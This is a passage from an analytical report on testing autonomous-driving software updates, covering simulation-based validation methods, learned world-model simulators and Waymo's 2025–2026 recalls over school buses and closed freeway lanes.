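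In 52 of these, the system replaced the person whose unexpected action had started the conflict, and it avoided every collision. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the software only had to drive as programmed, without running the red light or drifting out of its lane, to avoid the crash. A collection of human crashes also cannot include crashes caused by faults specific to the software.

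In the other 39, the system had to respond to someone else's action. It avoided 20 collisions without an emergency manoeuvre, often by slowing down early. In three, another vehicle ran into it from behind, much as in the original crash. The remaining 16 required hard braking or swerving. In those 16, Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo's system avoided 12 collisions and NIEON, the attentive reference driver, avoided 10.

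Waymo's system and NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, both avoided all seven collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming vehicles in the wrong lane. They differed in the nine conflicts at junctions, where Waymo's system avoided five collisions and NIEON avoided three. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* says the system outperformed the attentive driver. The estimated injury risk is better evidence for this than the two extra collisions avoided, because it was lower for Waymo's system in all six crashes NIEON failed to avoid.

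Waymo's system did better mainly because it reacted earlier, and both reaction times came from models. In three of the six crashes, NIEON, the reference driver, had not started to brake or swerve before the impact, so a slightly faster reference driver could have changed the comparison. NIEON also took over from Waymo's system at the start of each conflict, at the speed and position the system had chosen. The comparison therefore covers only what happens after a conflict begins and doesn't measure which driver is better at avoiding conflicts.

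The researchers reconstructed each crash in only one way, although the police records varied in detail. They also left out most of the uninvolved traffic, which could have left more room to swerve than in the real crash. Where the records did not show who had run a red light, the researchers assumed it was the other driver. Scanlon and colleagues suggest simulating several plausible versions of each crash instead, which would show how many of the 12 successes depend on such choices.

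The two Waymo studies have very different amounts of observation behind them:

| | Safety-driver takeovers | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Traffic, sensor data and the car's movement up to the takeover, and what others did afterwards | The crash and its outcome, with photographs, witness statements, video or recorded speeds in some cases |
| Modelled | The car's movement after the takeover, other people's reactions where paths overlapped, and injuries | Movements before the crash, all sensor data, both drivers' responses, and injuries |

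In both, Waymo ran its real driving software in a simulated car, so nobody observed how a physical car would have behaved.

### Using simulation to sharpen a road estimate

The Waymo studies use simulation to fill in events that never took place. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use it to make an average from real driving more precise. Engineers first collect *n* paired drives, each with a real result and a simulated one, such as the closest distance to another vehicle. They then simulate *N* further drives for which they have no real result from the software under test, and calculate:

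estimate = real average + β × (simulated average of extra drives − simulated average of paired drives)

Suppose that in 100 paired drives the closest distance averaged 10 metres in reality and 9.5 in simulation, and that in 1,000 extra simulated drives it averaged 9 metres. The paired drives were apparently a little easier than usual, so with β equal to 1 the estimate of the real average falls from 10 to 9.5 metres. In practice, β is the slope of a line fitted to real results plotted against simulated ones, reduced slightly because *N* is limited.

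The simulator does not have to be accurate for this to work. If it overstated every distance by 3 metres, the error would disappear in the subtraction. What matters is the correlation ρ between simulated and real results, because the variance of the estimate falls to this fraction of its original value:

1 − ρ² × *N* / (*n* + *N*)

With 500 paired drives, the extra simulations would make the estimate as precise as one from this many real drives:

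| Correlation | With 5,000 extra simulations | With unlimited simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 545 | 549 |
| 0.8 | about 1,200 | about 1,390 |
| 0.95 | about 2,800 | about 5,130 |

When the correlation is weak, more computing power achieves almost nothing.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested the method on real cars using 138 drives through junctions and 75 along bends. A simulator that rebuilds scenes from recordings supplied a matching result for each drive, plus 781 extra results for junctions and 423 for bends. The team measured the closest distance to another vehicle and how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. The correlations between real and simulated results were above 0.9, and the variance fell by 70 to 83%. For the closest distance at junctions, matching the precision of the 138 paired drives with real driving alone would have taken 807 drives.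 An 83% cut in variance narrows the margin of error by only 59%, because the margin depends on the square root of the variance.

These correlations may be high partly because each simulation began from the drive it had to predict. If the simulated car follows nearly the same path through the same traffic, its closest distance to another vehicle will be nearly the same. The same software drove in every recording, so the experiment does not show what happens after an update.

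Another experiment, in which the software under test did no real driving, used open-loop simulations from the nuPlan dataset to predict the results of closed-loop ones, which take more computing. At junctions, with 565 pairs and 1,320 extra runs, the variance fell by up to 22%. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results was only about 0.43 for one measure, how often the car came within a second of a collision. Training a small neural network to predict the closed-loop result from several open-loop measures and features of the scene raised the best reduction to 35%. The experiment shows that the statistical method works, but it doesn't test how well any simulator matches real driving.

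A simulator can contribute little, as a test on a four-legged robot showed. Over 200 paired runs, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was 0.07, and adding 400 simulations barely changed the variance of the estimate. A trained network raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6%, partly because the runs used for training could not also be used in the estimate.

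### From the old version to the next, and from ordinary driving to emergencies

A developer would like to use such a correlation to approve an update, with an argument like this:

1. In paired drives with the old version, the simulated and real results were closely correlated.
2. The same relationship holds for the new version.
3. It also holds in rare, dangerous events.
4. Thousands of simulations therefore give an accurate estimate of how often the new version will crash.

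Luo and colleagues provide evidence that the first statement holds for two everyday measures. They do not claim the other statements, and they list methods that adapt to changing software as future work.

Suppose the simulator overstates the old version's closest distances by half a metre on average. The new version brakes harder, and the brake model is less accurate under hard braking, so the error grows to 1.5 metres. If engineers correct the new results using the error measured for the old version, their estimate will still be a metre too high. Running more simulations will narrow the margin of error but won't remove this bias.

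Paired real and simulated drives with the new version can reveal whether the simulator's average error has changed. If the difference between real and simulated distances typically varies by 2 metres from drive to drive, about 30 supervised drives would have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-metre change in the average error. That is far less driving than the millions of miles needed to measure a crash rate, but it detects changes only in ordinary driving.

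A high correlation is harder to achieve in emergencies because the results vary less. If a simulator's distances were wrong by about half a metre, at random, and the real distances in ordinary traffic varied by about 5 metres, the correlation would be 0.995. Among near-collisions, where the real distances might vary by perhaps 30 centimetres, the same simulator would have a correlation of 0.51. Its errors are probably larger in emergencies as well, since hard braking and sudden swerves take the models closer to their limits.

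Crash rates pose another problem because, if none of the 500 paired drives includes a crash, every real result is zero and there is no correlation to calculate. Engineers can measure near-misses instead, but they need separate evidence that fewer near-misses mean fewer crashes. Luo and colleagues say their method covers averages and may not capture the rare, extreme results that matter most for safety.

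The argument is sound under much narrower conditions. The paired drives must come from the new version and include enough of the events in question for engineers to measure a correlation. Both the paired and the extra drives must also be a random sample of the driving that the estimate covers. Developers often save recordings because something interesting happened, so they would have to correct for that selection. For everyday measures such as lane-keeping, a developer could meet these conditions with a few weeks of supervised driving. For serious collisions, it would need to stage emergencies on a track, and the result would apply only to those emergencies, not to the overall crash rate.

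### A range for each simulated result

Sim2Val gives a margin of error for an average, while conformal prediction uses past errors to show how far to trust a single simulated result. With 99 paired tests, engineers calculate the difference between the real and simulated distance in each and sort the differences by size. If the 90th smallest is 1.2 metres, they report every new simulated distance as plus or minus 1.2 metres. At least 90% of such ranges will contain the real value, whatever pattern the simulator's errors follow, though a poor simulator will produce wide ranges.

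Knowing the size of a simulator's error lets engineers separate clear results from doubtful ones. If the error is up to 1.2 metres either way, a simulated gap of 3 metres to a pedestrian means a real gap of 1.8 to 4.2 metres, which is a fairly safe pass. A simulated gap of 1 metre could be a collision in reality, so that scenario should be tested on a track. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly recommend leaving a verdict unresolved when a plausible simulator error could reverse it.

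The 90% is an average over all tests. If 95% of the scenarios are routine and the ranges are right in 92% of those, the ranges could be right in only 52% of the emergencies and still reach 90% overall. Calibrating on emergencies alone would avoid this, but a 99.9% guarantee would need at least 999 emergency tests.

The guarantee also requires that the new test could just as well have been one of the old ones, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability and that an update can break. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes this danger in software that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. Engineers have reliable labels only for synthetic images, so they calibrate on those, but the software makes larger errors on real ones. The resulting ranges are too narrow, and nothing in the output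 shows that the guarantee has failed.

Conformal prediction therefore depends on measurements of the real car as much as Sim2Val does. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) builds such ranges from simulated driving and acknowledges that nobody can guarantee they are valid on the road without testing them there.

### Missing and mistaken labels in road data

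All these comparisons assume that the road data correctly record what happened, which is difficult when that depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a safety monitor brakes the car and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad point out that someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, often with the kind of simulation that Schwall and colleagues used. An error in the simulator can then end up in the road data used to check it.

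Salako and Muhammad studied a simpler fault, in which the log records that the monitor made a mistake but not whether it missed a danger or braked unnecessarily. In their example, an assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor is extremely reliable. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions, followed by one mistake. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who does not know the type of mistake needs to see about 10 billion more correct decisions, while one who does know needs about 10 trillion.

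Knowing the type of mistake makes the assessor more cautious because that type might be almost impossible if the monitor were as reliable as hoped, so seeing it is strong evidence that the monitor is less reliable. When the types are unknown, an assessor can avoid false optimism by calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. The results apply only between significant software updates.

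Their analysis does not cover wrong labels, which can also hide the effect of an update. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 takeovers prevented a collision. A simulation correctly labels 8 of them but also reports a collision in 1% of the other 990, so engineers count 18 collisions, more than half of them false. If an update halves the true number to 5, the count in another 1,000 takeovers falls only to 14, a drop of 22% instead of 50%.

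## Simulators learned from driving data

When new software steers away from the recorded path, the stored camera images no longer match the car's position. Learned simulators avoid this by generating new images from wherever the simulated car is. Some reconstruct one recorded scene in three dimensions and redraw it from new viewpoints. Others, called world models, learn from many recordings how scenes usually develop and generate a new scene moment by moment.

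Developers want both kinds largely because of end-to-end driving software. Engineers can test a conventional planner with a list of objects, but testing an end-to-end network requires realistic camera images and sometimes lidar data. NVIDIA, which publishes an end-to-end model called Alpamayo, writes that open-loop evaluation is no longer sufficient for such models. Applied Intuition (2025), a company that sells simulation software, says that hand-built virtual worlds are not realistic or fast enough to test these models on millions of scenarios.

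### From a command to the next image

To reconstruct a scene, engineers start with the recorded images and the camera's position for each one. In Gaussian splatting, the scene becomes a cloud of coloured, semi-transparent blobs. The renderer calculates each pixel by adding up the blobs along the line of sight, nearest first:

pixel colour = Σ cᵢ × αᵢ × (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob *i* and αᵢ is the share of light it blocks, so nearer blobs reduce the contribution of those behind them. Training moves, stretches and recolours the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones. A neural radiance field (NeRF) adds up colour along the line of sight in a similar way, but a neural network supplies the colour and density at each point.

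When the driving software brakes or steers, a vehicle model calculates the car's new position, and the renderer draws the scene from there. The rendering works best close to the original route. If the new software swings wide around a parked van, the camera may face pavement that the van hid throughout the recording. The training images don't show that pavement, so the picture may have holes or smears there.

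A world model generates new images rather than redrawing a stored scene. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a model that takes the recent images and the car's planned movement, expressed as a small change of position at each time step, and generates the next images. The driving software responds with a new plan, and the cycle repeats. The model can fill in whatever the car turns towards, but errors can build up because each generated image helps determine the next.

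Generating images this way is slow. ZYT-World produces four frames a second for a set of seven cameras, using two graphics processors. Software that needs ten frames a second would take 2.5 seconds to drive one simulated second, and a suite of 10,000 twenty-second scenarios would occupy the two processors for almost six days.

How often the simulated planner updates its plan can also affect the test result. In the simulations in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the planner makes a new plan every 16 generated frames, or 0.53 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels almost 11 metres between plans. If the real car replanned ten times a second, the simulated car could react to a pedestrian about 0.4 seconds later than the real one, and engineers might blame the new software for the delay.

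Both methods still need an accurate brake model. ZYT-World takes movements as input, so engineers first have to work out how the car would move in response to a brake command.

### What developers have built

Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change how the car drives, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can also rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users, or set the weather, the time of day or an entire scene by describing them in words.

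Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The company argues that a simulator trained only on Waymo's recordings would be limited to situations its fleet has encountered, while Genie 3 has learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo also says its model stays consistent on new routes where Gaussian splatting breaks down.

NVIDIA combines both approaches. According to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation*, NuRec reconstructs recorded scenes, Cosmos world models generate variations in weather and lighting, and AlpaSim runs the driving software in closed loop. AlpaSim is open source and comes with more than 900 reconstructed scenes. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) lists regression testing among AlpaSim's uses. In a public AlpaSim competition described in *Lao Siji* (2026), the other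 road users repeat their recorded movements, so they cannot react to the simulated car even though the simulator can produce new camera views.

Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, has a series of world models called GAIA. With *GAIA-2* (2025), engineers can specify the car's motion, the other road users, the weather and the road layout. Its successor, GAIA-3, can also show the same scene as the cameras on a different vehicle would see it. Waabi uses reconstruction instead. The company says it automatically turns lidar and camera recordings into digital copies of the places where it drives, then uses the reconstructed objects in new dangerous scenarios.

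### Realistic images and realistic driving

Developers of world models often score them on appearance. A standard measure, Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), uses a neural network to turn each real or generated clip into a set of numbers, then compares the averages and spreads of those numbers. With just one number per clip, averages m₁ and m₂, and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the distance would be:

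(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

An FVD of zero is a perfect match. FVD is calculated without the commands given to the car, so a model could score well even if the car in its videos kept going after the software had braked. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, questions whether a better FVD means a better simulator. Xiaomi uses its world model to test its own driving software, yet *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports FVD and a similar score for single images as the model's public benchmark results.

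Waabi argues that paired tests are the most direct way to measure realism. Overall statistics can hide large errors. For example, if the real car brakes hard for a pedestrian but not for a shadow, and the simulated car does the opposite, both cars have the same total of one hard stop.

Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* describes how Waabi copies one moment of a recorded drive into the simulator, including the sensor data and the state of the driving software. Waabi then lets the simulation run and measures how far the virtual truck departs from what the real one did. The University of Toronto's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators* reports that the company's 99.7% realism score is based on these differences in path. This is better evidence than an image score because it measures driving. But as with other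 replays, close agreement on the recorded path is weak evidence that the simulator will be accurate when an update makes the truck leave that path.

*Beyond the Benchmark* compares the plans that the same planner made from real camera frames and from the simulator's versions of those frames. After four seconds, the planned positions differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the planner made the same stop-or-go choice on 99.0% of frames. The agreement is close, but the comparison covers only scenes that a camera recorded. It can't be extended to the images that the world model generates after the car acts, because they have no real counterparts.

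NVIDIA states on a product page that AlpaSim reduces the variance of real-world measures by up to 83%. Luo and colleagues found the same maximum reduction for reconstructed scenes, but they used an unnamed internal simulator, so their study does not establish that the public version of AlpaSim performs as well.

Other claims are harder to assess. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirrored real driving results in early studies, but it gives no rate of agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how close the match was. Waymo calls its simulations "hyper-realistic" but gave no measurement of their agreement with real driving when it introduced the model.

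### Rebuilding one street

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) directly compared test verdicts from simulation with verdicts from real driving, though on a very small scale. Its tool turns a recorded drive into a scenario for the CARLA simulator. It takes the road layout from OpenStreetMap, detects the parked cars in the recording and places similar ones in CARLA. It also trains Gaussian-splatting models on the recorded images. CARLA calculates the car's movement, and the splatting models supply the camera view.

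A DAVE-2 network steered a Volkswagen Passat along a 450-metre residential street in Munich, with three bends and parked cars narrowing the lane. The network used the front camera, and a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The network then drove the reconstructed street with CARLA's own images and with the splatted ones. The researchers did three runs in each setting.

| | Real street | CARLA with splatted images | CARLA with its own images |
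|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of the route covered | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Share of positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | not reported |
| Average distance outside it, when outside | 0 m | 0.49 m | not reported |
| Average steering jitter | 1.17 rad/s | 0.87 rad/s | not reported |

With CARLA's own images, every run was a false alarm. The car left the road twice and crashed into another car once. The road and parked cars were the same in both simulations, so the difference in images probably caused the false alarms. This is good evidence that more realistic images can remove false alarms.

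This result is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate. The car completed the route but was outside the corridor for two-thirds of it, typically by half a metre, which could be enough to scrape a parked car. The parked cars were also the least accurate part of the reconstruction. Their outlines had an overlap score of 0.577 with those in the real images, compared with 0.847 for the road (1 is a perfect match).

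Because the real car never failed, the experiment could not show whether the simulator would miss a real failure. Three runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. Cam2Sim does not yet reconstruct moving road users, and the network controlled only the steering, so the results provide no evidence about whether the car would stop for a pedestrian.

### Five levels of evidence for a world model

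Engineers can partly check a reconstruction against the recording it came from. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that a future generated by a world model cannot be checked this way. Engineers normally test untrusted driving software in a trusted simulator, but here the simulator is also learned software that nobody has validated.

Oefinger and colleagues' other main argument is that a world model's predictions are unreliable for actions that drivers rarely took in the training recordings. They call this the action-coverage gap. It arises because the model learns p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and the action a, from the actions those drivers chose.

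People seldom brake hard on an empty road. A world model trained on their driving might therefore show the car slowing too gently, or add an obstacle ahead because hard braking and obstacles usually occur together. If an update makes the car brake where human drivers would not, the model is least reliable in those situations.

The paper proposes five levels of evidence, each of which requires the one below:

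| Level | What the developer has to show | What a simulated verdict is then worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video is realistic and stable | Nothing, since the scene might ignore the car's actions |
| L1: action-robust | Different commands lead to suitably different scenes | Still nothing, since the responses might be physically wrong |
| L2: envelope-declared | Responses are valid under stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator refuses anything outside them | It is valid within those limits |
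| L3: failure-attributable | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure | Failures outside the limits are visible but still do not count |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Simulated and real results correlate within the limits | It counts as evidence of safety |

Oefinger and colleagues tried parts of the lower levels on two openly available world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, divided evenly among eight types of manoeuvre. Each model generated a video from a commanded path, and a separate neural network then estimated the path and manoeuvre shown in the video.

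| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | **151.3** | 159.4 |
| FVD variant more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | **51.6** | 86.1 |
| Difference between generated and real sets of paths (lower is better) | 2.72 | **2.59** |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | **54%** |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | **2.35 m** |
| Path mismatch after allowing for delays (lower is better) | 97.3 | **41.5** |
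| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | **28%** |
| Growth of the average error | 1.06 m per second | **0.53 m per second** |
| Longest time with an average error of 1.8 m or less | 1.6 s | **3.2 s** |

Vista's videos looked more realistic, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. Both passed the test for L1 because they produced the right manoeuvre much more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. Neither reached L2, because the researchers compared the videos with the commands and not with how a real car would have moved.

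Even Epona is poorly suited to testing a brake update. An emergency stop from 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², takes about 3.2 seconds. Vista would exceed the error limit halfway through, and Epona would only just stay within it. The limit, half the width of an American traffic lane, is far too loose when a 30-centimetre gap determines the test result. Both models also did badly when the car stopped or started moving.

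The comparison shows that a model that produces better-looking video can be worse at following actions, but two models are too few to show how often this happens. The models differ in design, training data and size, so the cause is unknown. The network that estimated the paths was off by an average of 0.77 metres on real clips. The Vista videos came from an earlier benchmark, while the researchers generated the Epona videos after converting the commands to Epona's format.

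The five levels are a proposal, and Oefinger and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether they are sufficient together, distinct from one another and in the right order. The order could be challenged because paired tests might show that simulated and real verdicts agree (L4) before anyone has a method for tracing the cause of a failure (L3). There is also no general method yet for detecting when a world model is being used outside its reliable range, and the real failure data needed for L3 are scarce.

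### Sorting real failures from simulator faults

A simulated crash can be unrelated to the driving software. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping separate records of what engineers requested, what the simulator produced and which results are valid evidence. If engineers request a pedestrian on a rainy night and the simulator produces a daytime scene with only vehicles, the run does not count towards testing in rain. An emergency stop caused by a break in the simulated map does not count as a failure of the driving software.

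They first applied the method to 1,219 events from simulations with TeraSim and the traffic simulator SUMO. Of these, 230 were valid failures of the driving software, 299 were other valid dangerous situations, and 690 (57%) were simulator faults. A developer that counted every collision or emergency stop as a software failure would have badly misjudged its software. The percentage may not hold for world models that generate video, which can make different kinds of mistakes.

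Cui and colleagues also tried DriveArena, a platform that combines simulated traffic with a model that generates camera images. They requested 360 runs with two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, under six descriptions of weather and traffic. The simulator completed 174 of the 180 five-second runs but only 130 of the 180 runs lasting 7.5 seconds. In one group of 15 longer runs, UniAD never responded, so those runs gave no evidence about its driving. On a second set of routes, 74 of 80 runs were complete. The researchers did not use these runs to judge the realism of the images or the safety of the planners.

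WM-Cov also helps choose which events to examine. Selecting 100 of the 1,219 events for variety alone produced 17 valid failures and 58 simulator faults. WM-Cov's selection contained 99 valid failures and no simulator faults, with almost as much variety. The comparison favours WM-Cov because its selection penalised events already labelled as faults, so its success depends on those labels. In an audit of 141 events, the labels matched exactly for only 41%. Most disagreements were about whether a failure was a duplicate, and the audit identified every simulator fault correctly. However, the researchers did the audit themselves and did not compare the events with real driving.

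World models also make it harder to compare two software versions scenario by scenario. Because the simulated world reacts to the car, two versions that start in the same scene may soon face different traffic. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend generating the interaction anew for each planner. As with flaky tests, engineers need many runs of each version, because a single new failure could come from a run with harder conditions rather than from the update.

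Other road users in the simulation also have to react realistically. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares 1,715 simulated vehicles with recorded traffic, including how hard they accelerate or brake and how close they come to a collision. It compares overall distributions, so a match would not show that each vehicle responded correctly to the car in front of it.

### Checking an invented future

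Learned simulators can make the camera view more realistic, as Cam2Sim did, and show the software situations that a fleet might not meet in years. But Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that building a simulator from real data does not by itself show that its test results match those of physical tests. Waymo, which simulated an elephant, would need a lidar recording of a real one just to check the simulated sensor data, and a real encounter to check how the animal moves.

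For less unusual scenes, engineers can create the missing recordings on a closed course. A crew could record hard stops and swerves that human drivers rarely make. Engineers would give the world model the first second of each recording and the car's measured movement, have it generate the rest, and compare the result with what the real sensors recorded. They would then run the driving software on both versions to see whether any differences changed its decisions. These recordings would have to stay out of the world model's training data.

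Such tests would not cover a tornado or an elephant, but if the software fails in one of those scenes, engineers can still watch the video, decide whether the events are plausible and look for the fault. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because the world model may have made the elephant easier to detect than a real one, and no recording would reveal the mistake.

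## What happened on the road after updates had passed their tests

Some faults appear only in traffic, after the software has passed every test. In the United States, a developer that decides its driving software has a safety defect files a recall report with NHTSA. Owners or operators rarely need to take the cars to a garage, because the developer can send them new software.

The date of a recall is a poor guide to when the developer fixed the fault. For example, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* concerns cars that drove into chains and gates, but it covers only software older than the release of 7 November 2024. In other cases, Waymo filed the recall before it had a remedy. The reports describe the defect, the company's decisions and the repair, but contain very little about testing.

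### An update that sent cars past school buses

American drivers generally must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, is extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (Waymo, 2025) traces this to Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way.

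The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. The fault came from combining an old part with a new one, as did the failure of the retrained perception network in CARLA, so a test of the new predictor alone might have shown an improvement.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing school buses at a higher rate. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The correction reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

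Supervised driving could easily have missed this fault. If the fleet drove 2 million miles a week, it covered about 14 million miles in the seven weeks when the citations occurred, and received one citation for every 1.2 million miles. A candidate driven for 100,000 miles would have had only an 8% chance of producing one. Even if there were ten times as many events as citations, the chance of seeing at least one event would have been a little under 60%.

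Waymo said only that it rolled out the correction after "successful validation". It did not say whether engineers had replayed the recorded events, simulated new ones or parked a real bus on a test track.

### Violations after the school-bus correction

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports (NHTSA, 2025, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). On 24 November, Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district listing 19 violations (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one recorded case, a car passed a stopped bus while a student was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*) and wanted the cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. The correction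 was still reaching cars until 17 November, so the total of 19 alone does not show whether it worked.

Stronger evidence came after 6 November 2026, when NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. If Waymo's dates are right, the cars in those incidents were running the corrected software or a later version.

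The correction therefore did not end the violations. This does not show that the original fault survived, because a later release could have introduced a new one, or the cars could have been passing buses for several reasons from the start. NHTSA has not yet determined the causes.

The violations may also have become less frequent. For example, if there were 12 incidents in the eight weeks before the correction and 20 in the 30 weeks after it, most would have come after the correction even though the weekly rate fell by more than half. NHTSA's public filing does not give the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post on the filing. Bot Mutiny also reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue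 a ticket, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes lasted longer and led to two recalls. The table combines Waymo's filings with press accounts of the November recall.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Software on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix, in which cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones | Fifth-generation system, before any correction |
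| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction | Fifth generation, after a first round of changes |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the fleet and began returning to freeways on 25 June | Fifth generation with the recall remedy |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight events in closed lanes | Fifth and sixth generations |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Not clear whether they had an update dated 6 November |

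After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation learned of and responded to closures. Those changes did not prevent the May events, which involved cones rather than ramp signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to issue a recall.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (Waymo, 2026), Waymo said its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway driving. Waymo did not name a release that had introduced the fault, and the production dates go back to March 2022, so the fault looks more like an old gap in the software's abilities than a regression.

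Waymo amended the filing on 2 July, after it had installed the remedy. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Outside the car, Waymo changed how it identified planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help. Waymo did not describe any test of the remedy in either version of the filing.

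The press accounts show that Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the June remedy, but they don't establish that the cars repeated the same error for the same reason. Every fifth-generation car that could drive without a person had the remedy by 29 June, so any such car that entered a closed lane in October was running that software or a later version. The June recall did not cover the sixth-generation system, and the press accounts do not separate the autumn events by generation.

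The 6 November update is even harder to judge. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), it was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which could mean routing trips away from closures rather than teaching the car to handle them. Three cars entered closed lanes three days later, but they may not have had the update yet, since the school-bus correction took 12 days to reach the whole fleet.

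The day after those three entries, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The June remedy had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A moving police roadblock might not have triggered that behaviour, in which case the remedy was too specific to the earlier incidents to help with a closely related one.

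California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" that remained despite corrective actions. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second such pause in 2026. Waymo said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

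On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars of both generations. It still had no permanent remedy for closed lanes at the end of the month, so it kept the cars off freeways. It had taken a similar approach to flooded roads that spring, when cars on faster roads might detect deep water and slow down but not stop. In its acknowledgement of that recall, NHTSA described tighter weather limits and new maps as an interim measure. Restricting where a car may drive is much easier to verify than a change in its behaviour, but it leaves the fault in the software.

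The other November recall concerned junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed this update on 6 November, two weeks before the recall became public. Two weeks is too short to judge whether the update worked.

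### Thirteen events on three days

The 13 spring events took place on three days, seven of them on a single day. Every car in a fleet runs nearly the same software, so when one misreads a line of cones, the cars behind it are likely to do the same. Human drivers also follow each other into mistakes, but their habits differ.

The thirteen recordings may amount to only about three independent examples of a closure. Engineers can rebuild each one in simulation and move the cones, change the light or add traffic, but the variants will still resemble those few sites. A fix could pass thousands of these variants and still fail at a closure that uses barrels, or one where a lorry has flattened half the cones. For the final check, engineers need recordings from other sites, or from sites they held back while developing the fix.

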